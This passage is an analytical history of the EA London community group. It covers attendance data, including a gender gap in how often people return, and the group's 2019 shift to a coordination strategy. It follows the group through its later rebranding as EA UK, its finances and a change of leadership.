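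Other formats did less well. In one session, which the organisers borrowed from a Czech retreat, people explained concepts to each other. Participants at the Czech retreat had rated it the most useful session, but in London it scored 5.0 after adjustment and was among the lowest-rated activities. Structured disagreements were also disappointing, partly because people didn't know enough about some of the topics to hold firm views. These sessions may still have helped the one-to-ones by giving people something to talk about.

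Sixteen of the 25 respondents thought the weekend was at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. They answered before they'd had time to act on anything, so this mostly measures enthusiasm. Some comments were more concrete. One person had decided to take a master's degree, and others had received useful criticism of their career plans.

In August and September 2018, EA London held three retreats at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, which houses people working on EA projects. The first two were a Life Review Weekend and a Careers Week, and the third was a combined holiday and "unconference" for 26 guests. According to the impact report, the third received the worst feedback of any event its author could remember, often about diversity and inclusion.

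### Why fewer women came back

By then Kirsten, who had worked with Nash on the group's attendance records, had found that men were clearly more likely than women to return. From June 2016 to early March 2018, 681 men and 601 women came to at least one event. 208 of the men (31%) came again, compared with 120 of the women (20%). Only 12 women came to seven or more events, compared with 44 men. Nash had used software to guess people's gender from their names and then corrected some entries by hand. Neither a few mistakes nor chance would account for a gap this large.

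The share of women also depended on the type of event:

| Women's share of attendances | 2016 | 2017 | Early 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socials | 40% | 33% | 34% |
| Other events | 56% | 45% | 49% |

Newcomers to socials were more likely to return in 2016–17, so some of the gap might be because women more often started with other events. This effect is probably small. Socials made up 39% of women's attendances and 51% of men's in 2017. At the 2016–17 return rates, that difference would lower the women's rate by only about one percentage point, while the gap is more than ten points.

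Kirsten then held two focus groups in summer 2018, one with four men and one with three women, including herself. The participants were among the most frequent attendees of their gender. Both groups valued the ideas, the learning, help with careers and the company of people with similar values, but disliked the time events took and sometimes felt ill-informed. Several people were tired of having the same conversation at every social. The women emphasised the time commitment more. They also described anti-feminist views and minor incidents of sexual harassment, but said these had little effect on whether they came and that EA was no worse than other places.

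As Kirsten recognised, such problems had not driven these women away, so their answers are weak evidence of why others left. Even so, an organiser elsewhere stopped holding pub socials immediately after reading the results and moved towards discussion-based events.

The attendance figures became part of a wider dispute on the Forum. *Making discussions in EA groups inclusive*, by ten people from groups underrepresented in EA, described the kinds of discussion they had found alienating. According to a published response, they explained the London figures by saying that alienating discussions put women off returning. The critics thought this would require an exceptionally large number of such discussions, and that it was hard to reconcile with the high ratings for welcomingness in a survey of the whole movement. They didn't claim to know the true cause, but thought it was too early to assume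 this one.

A commenter answered with feedback from the EA Hotel. Seventeen guests at the unconference had completed a form, and four mentioned gender when asked what had made them uncomfortable. One had heard a somewhat sexist comment and hadn't known what to do about it. Another wrote that some women and queer men felt excluded because the mostly male crowd talked over them or failed to greet them. The commenter added that women had rated EA as less welcoming than men did, and that an average across a mostly male movement would hide this.

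Other commenters pointed out that only one of the four complaints clearly concerned an offensive remark, while the rest were about the atmosphere. Some people might prefer the company of people like themselves, so a mostly male group could become more male even if nobody behaves badly. One participant thought this sorting might be harmless, or even make people happier overall. The commenter who had quoted the feedback thought icebreakers would help whichever explanation was right, and the critics agreed.

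The critics were right that the evidence didn't establish a cause. If women would otherwise have returned as often as men, alienating discussions would have had to drive away about a third of those who would have come back, which is a lot for one cause. But the sceptics' survey was no better evidence, because it reached people who were still involved. The retreat feedback came from people committed enough to spend several days with the group, whereas most of the women missing from later events had come only once. A lack of interest in EA isn't an obvious explanation either, because women came to talks about as often as men. They were less likely to come to the group's socials, and Kirsten observed that this was true even of a Disney princess film marathon. She suggested interviewing women who had attended several events and then stopped.

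## Coordination as the strategy, from 2019 to 2026

At the start of 2019, David Nash, by then EA London's only full-time employee, wrote a strategy that made coordination the group's purpose. The group would connect Londoners already interested in EA to useful people, ideas and resources. Nash wanted this work, together with general support such as feedback and information, to make up at least 80% of the group's activity. He posted the strategy on the EA Forum in August, five months after publishing much of the thinking behind it in his lessons from 2018.

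### Why Nash moved away from events

In the lessons, Nash pointed out that a group built around events competes with family, friends, hobbies and Netflix. A group that sends people useful information doesn't have to win that competition, and its members may be more willing to turn up when an event is relevant to them. This matters most for people with demanding jobs, who may have the most to offer other members.

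Nash also thought events were useful mainly for the connections people made, and less for what they learned. He saw a community as many one-to-one relationships between members, and wanted them to know each other and not only the organiser. His theory of change was therefore that useful connections make people more likely to find and choose better careers and donations, and so do more good.

Nash gave several reasons why coordination suited London. He believed the movement was poor at matching talented people to important problems. Many EA organisations had London offices, and members of other groups often passed through. The community was also large enough for members to start networks in their own workplaces, which he expected to work better than mass outreach by staff. He chose the strategy partly to fit his own skills, so another organiser might reasonably have chosen differently.

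The weak point is the claim that connections lead to better decisions. Nash's evidence was a set of cases, such as introductions in 2017 between people who were thinking of leaving teaching. He didn't estimate how many people in these cases would have made the same changes anyway.

### What the group kept and what it dropped

EA London kept its monthly socials and its monthly newsletter, which listed jobs, research and events. Nash held one-to-one career talks and introduced people to mentors. Mentoring gave experienced members an easy way to help and showed newer ones what they could get from the group. A public directory let members contact each other directly, and small events brought together people in the same profession or cause. Nash also wrote to people who had shown some interest in EA on Facebook or LinkedIn but might never have come to an event.

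The strategy also listed what the group would no longer focus on.

| Former or possible aim | Why Nash set it aside |
|---|---|
| Raising awareness of EA | Other organisations and word of mouth did it better |
| Increasing attendance | It drew attention away from busy people and those active in other communities |
| Teaching skills | People learn more from work, study or specialist training than from one-off workshops |
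| Fundraising | Other EA groups had usually raised little |
| Reaching wealthy or influential people | Other organisations had more experience |
| Pushing members to be more dedicated | Nobody could predict who would respond, and pressure could put people off |

The group therefore expected to hold few or no pledge drives, large public events, skills workshops or retreats. Nash gave no separate reason for dropping retreats. Case studies would again provide much of the evidence of impact.

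### Crowded socials and Meetup

Nash supported his argument against growth with an example from 2017, when some socials drew 70 or more people. Many were new and had little interest in altruism, effectiveness or both. Long-term members and keen newcomers found it harder to make connections they valued, and Nash thought this made them less likely to return. He applied the same reasoning to the newsletter, where sensational links might bring more clicks but would lose readers' trust.

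This is plausible, but it is one organiser's impression. In 2016–17, a larger share of newcomers had returned after socials than after talks or workshops, but this doesn't show whether smaller socials would have done even better. EA London's attendance records might have allowed a comparison between large and small socials, but Nash didn't offer one.

His other example was the decision to stop using Meetup, which had been the group's largest contact list in early 2016. Nash argued that people often judge a community by their first contact with it, so a group should remove any route into it that makes only an average impression. Aaron Gertler of CEA asked whether Meetup had done harm or was just less useful than Facebook. Nash replied that it seemed to do harm as groups normally used it, though a closed Meetup group with entry questions might work. On Facebook, organisers could message people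 as they joined.

By closing a route into the group, EA London loses the committed members who would have come through it. Hilton had planned in 2016 to record how people found the group, but Nash gave no figures for how many active members had come from Meetup.

### Objections to the strategy

One commenter worried that all the group's proposed metrics rewarded people for doing more standard EA activities. For example, several members worked in government, and if they advised each other and reached senior jobs sooner, none of the metrics would record the benefit. The commenter also questioned the focus on people who were open to changing their cause or career, since someone already settled in a useful field could still guide others. Nash agreed with both points and said he might update the document. The second point matters for this strategy because settled professionals are the obvious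 mentors.

Another commenter doubted that EA London should cut back on skills events, because the people it wanted to attract like to learn and improve. Nash answered that people with experience in a subject should teach it, and that participants usually benefited most from the people they met at a workshop. He accepted that workshops could attract different people, but thought it inefficient to design one just to raise attendance. This only partly answers the objection, since an event has to interest people enough to attend before they can meet there.

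An organiser working on a national network in Germany thought the plan read a little like "let's do more of what works". Nash confirmed that he would spend most of his time much as he had the year before. He preferred to develop ideas through small trials, such as a regular "community spotlight" post. He had no plan to hire more people and would instead help young London organisations that could grow independently. This was a sensible use of one salary, though the group still had little evidence about which of its activities worked.

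### How many people took part

The *Landscape* post shows how few of the people interested in EA took part in the group's events. DavidNash and lynn published it in May 2019 and revised it after the pandemic began, so not all the figures describe 2019.

| People in London | Estimated involvement |
|---|---|
| Everyone aware of EA | Under 10% engage with EA London in any way |
| People highly engaged with EA | About 50% engage with EA London |
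| Newsletter subscribers | 2,200, about half of whom open each issue |
| Members of the directory | More than 150 |
| Regular attendees | Perhaps 100–200, coming about once a month |

The first two estimates are guesses that the post calls quite uncertain. Regular attendees usually went to a subgroup's events. The animal welfare group had 690 members, the software and technology group 460 and the finance group 100, but most subgroups met only occasionally. About 20 shared homes each had at least three residents interested in EA.

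By these guesses, a more typical person works in technology or finance, follows EA news and comes to an event every year or two, but might still be happy to advise someone entering the same career. If the guesses are roughly right, better events would do little to help most people interested in EA, though that doesn't show that a newsletter or an introduction helps them much either.

### From London to the wider movement

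In December 2019 Nash turned the London approach into advice for EA as a whole. In *Community vs network*, he contrasted a "community" of perhaps 10% of the people interested in EA with a wider "network" of the other 90%. The community goes to events or joins discussions online. People in the network might look for advice only once every few years, when they give money or consider a new job.

If the average person in the network does as much good as the average person in the community, the network does nine times as much in total. Even if the average community member does three times as much as the average network member, the network's total is still three times as large. Nash concluded that organisers should care less about a tight-knit community and more about giving many people one to three extra connections. He wanted fewer groups based on location and more based on a shared career, cause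 or interest.

The conclusion depends on the assumed ratio, and commenters thought it was far too low. Denkenberger would have been surprised if a typical community member did less than ten times as much good as a typical network member, and any ratio above nine reverses the conclusion. Another commenter noted that 80,000 Hours rates some career changes 100 or 1,000 times as highly as others. Nash replied that he held his ratios loosely, and that if exceptionally effective people were equally common in both groups, the network would have about ten times as many of them. His critic answered that even a slight difference in how common they were would make the two groups' averages very different.

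A further reply clarified that the 80,000 Hours ratings measure the difference its advice made, so they aren't direct evidence about how much good people do. Neither side's totals show how an organiser should spend the next hour, because that depends on how much an organiser's help changes what someone does, and nobody in the discussion had data on this. Denkenberger guessed that the community could influence its own members more than it could influence the network.

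One commenter worried that cause-based groups would make people less likely to change cause. Two years earlier, the commenter would probably have joined a global poverty or climate group, and thought that friendships there would have made it harder to leave. Nash replied that most people interested in EA were unsure which cause mattered most and would keep coming across other ideas in newsletters and on the Forum. He was more concerned about losing people whose questions EA didn't try to answer.

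By 2023 Nash was arguing that national groups should not make city groups their main activity. He cited EA London's records for 2016–18, which showed that about 75% of some 1,300 attendees came only once and 10% came four or more times. He took this to mean that most people weren't trying to become regulars. But an organiser elsewhere guessed that fewer than a quarter of their own group's attendees came only once in a year, so London's figure may be partly due to the kind of events it ran. A commenter with data from a survey of the movement added that 36% of respondents in London belonged to a local group, compared with 44% overall. Respondents also named local groups, along with personal contacts, as their best source of new connections. This is awkward for Nash's case, because he wanted organisers to provide connections.

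### Influence on other groups and funders

The clearest evidence of London's influence comes from other organisers' comments. Manuel Allgaier found the *Landscape* post and other London material useful for EA Berlin's strategy, and thought that coordinating and supporting subgroups seemed effective. Berlin had too few active subgroups to copy this directly, so Allgaier planned to keep organising events alongside one-to-ones. Risto Uuk told Nash that he found useful content for EA Estonia's newsletter in EA London's newsletter every month. The German organiser considered London further along a similar path and asked Nash for feedback. But Germany already had its own plan, so this shows interest in London's experience more than influence.

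*Community vs network* also influenced some organisers. One wrote in a later review that they were spending much more time on one-to-ones, partly because of the post. In 2022, another wrote advice on networking for EA groups and credited Nash with the suggestions to create directories, make one-to-ones a normal part of a group and introduce members to specialist communities.

The connection with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is mainly financial. According to Effective Altruism UK (2025), London donors fully funded community building until the end of 2018, and CEA has funded it since January 2019. CEA made 30 community building grants in 2019, worth $874,962 in total. CEA's *EA Community Building Grants* (2019) confirms that the programme still favoured groups moving to paid organisers, but there is no clear evidence that London's results shaped this policy.

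CEA did later use London as a success story. In *Examples of success from city and national groups*, the manager of CEA's grants programme quoted Andy Jones, who works at the AI company Anthropic. Jones had not thought about AI safety before joining EA London and credited a community of people he respected, saying "I came for the friends, stayed for the impact." The manager described the examples as cherry-picked, so they can't show how often this happens. Jones was also describing the kind of close community that Nash wanted organisers to emphasise less.

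Other resemblances are even weaker evidence of influence, because organisers could easily reach the same ideas without reading anything from EA London. CEA's guide *Types of groups* suggests that national groups hold one-to-ones and connect members with each other. Rocky, the director of EA NYC, wrote that the movement should make experienced professionals more welcome.

### Becoming EA UK

EA London launched a website and newsletter under the name EA UK in August 2022. Nash published most of the original proposal that December as *EA London rebranding to EA UK*. Only London, Oxford and Cambridge, home to about 14% of the UK's 67 million people, had paid group organisers. The group could offer newsletters, a directory, one-to-ones and project advice anywhere. People outside London might not ask a London group for help, and those who moved away from a hub might lose touch with EA altogether.

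The population figure probably overstates the gap, because people interested in EA are concentrated in London. But the change follows from the 2019 strategy, since someone who mainly wants advice or an introduction doesn't need to live near the organiser. EA UK would not manage other local groups or take over support for student groups, which CEA and others already provided. Events in London would continue. Nash recognised that members in the three cities might get less attention, and that people elsewhere might feel neglected if most jobs and events stayed in the hubs.

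### The public record after 2019

The EA Forum's list of posts about EA London has no annual review or general strategy for any year from 2020 to 2025, though it includes Nash's monthly EA updates into 2021 and the 2022 proposal. Some volunteers reviewed their own work. *What I learned in my first year of community building*, by one of the two main organisers of EA London Tech, reports that the group held 11 meetups in 2023, with 15 to 40 people at each.

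The trustees kept filing annual reports and accounts. The Charity Commission gives these totals:

| Year to March | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £52,760 | £69,370 |
| 2022 | £114,370 | £131,400 |
| 2023 | £252,550 | £239,970 |
| 2024 | £140,980 | £138,780 |
| 2025 | £136,490 | £77,080 |

The totals can include money that the charity passes on to other projects, so they aren't the cost of community building alone. In 2024–25 it passed on about £12,300. That leaves roughly £65,000 for the charity's own work, more than three times what EA London spent in Hilton's year. The charity also held about £99,000 for general use and community building, enough for around 18 months, although its policy was to keep enough for two to six months. Much of the £99,000 was CEA money for future periods.

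According to the 2024–25 report, one-to-one coaching took about 30% of staff and volunteer time that year, compared with 1% or less of Hilton's time in 2016–17. Community events and programmes took 20%, communications 15% and support for subgroups 10%. These are rough estimates made after the year ended.

The trustees wrote that the charity collected data to estimate its impact and referred readers to the section on achievements. That section has one sentence on community building, which says that EA UK provided coaching and organised events. It doesn't say how many people received coaching or what they did afterwards. According to Foresight Institute's *David Nash*, a short profile, Nash advised more than 1,000 professionals during his eight years running the group. That is about two or three a week, but the figure only measures how many people he advised, and Nash had come to distrust similar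 counts of attendance.

### A new director

EA UK advertised for a new director in June 2025, when its director was leaving. *EA UK is hiring a new Director!* (Rowe, 2025) described a one-person organisation with at least nine months of funding. The board wanted the new director to write their own strategy. Nash now recruits for 80,000 Hours. Hilton was a trustee during 2024–25 but is no longer on the Charity Commission's list.

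The board appointed Gergő Gáspár as director, apparently in early 2026. Effective Altruism UK's *Announcing the new Director of EA UK* says that Gáspár had founded AI Safety Hungary and built up a student group in Budapest that became EA Hungary. He had recently moved to London and expected to hire one or two people for operations, community and events.

Gáspár planned to adapt his general ideas about local and national groups to the UK. He had set them out in *The Three Pillars*, posted under his Forum name (gergo, 2026), where he recommended running courses, supporting people individually and helping them to meet each other. Much of this resembles Nash's approach, including the use of newsletters and directories and the doubts about most retreats. The main difference is that courses bring in new people, which Nash had largely left to other organisations. Gáspár estimated that one to five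 of every 100 people who take an introductory course eventually move into EA or AI safety work. He therefore advised organisers to concentrate on the most motivated and talented participants, though he acknowledged there was little good data on how to select them.

CEA's grants programme is changing at the same time. According to *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program*, EA Funds, which distributes donations to EA projects, will take over evaluating the grants. The EA Forum's *EA Community Building Grants* adds that existing groups still receive money but new ones can't apply, and that CEA has ended or transferred most of the programme's other support.

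Volunteers still run many of London's events. Gemma Paterson, an EA UK trustee, started quarterly sessions where people review their plans and work alongside each other. Other volunteers now run them. London Effective Giving, a community of people who have pledged part of their income to charity, hosted the *Quarterly Strategy Sprint (Q1'26) + Social*, which drew 16 people. The paid organiser had cut back on pledge drives seven years earlier.
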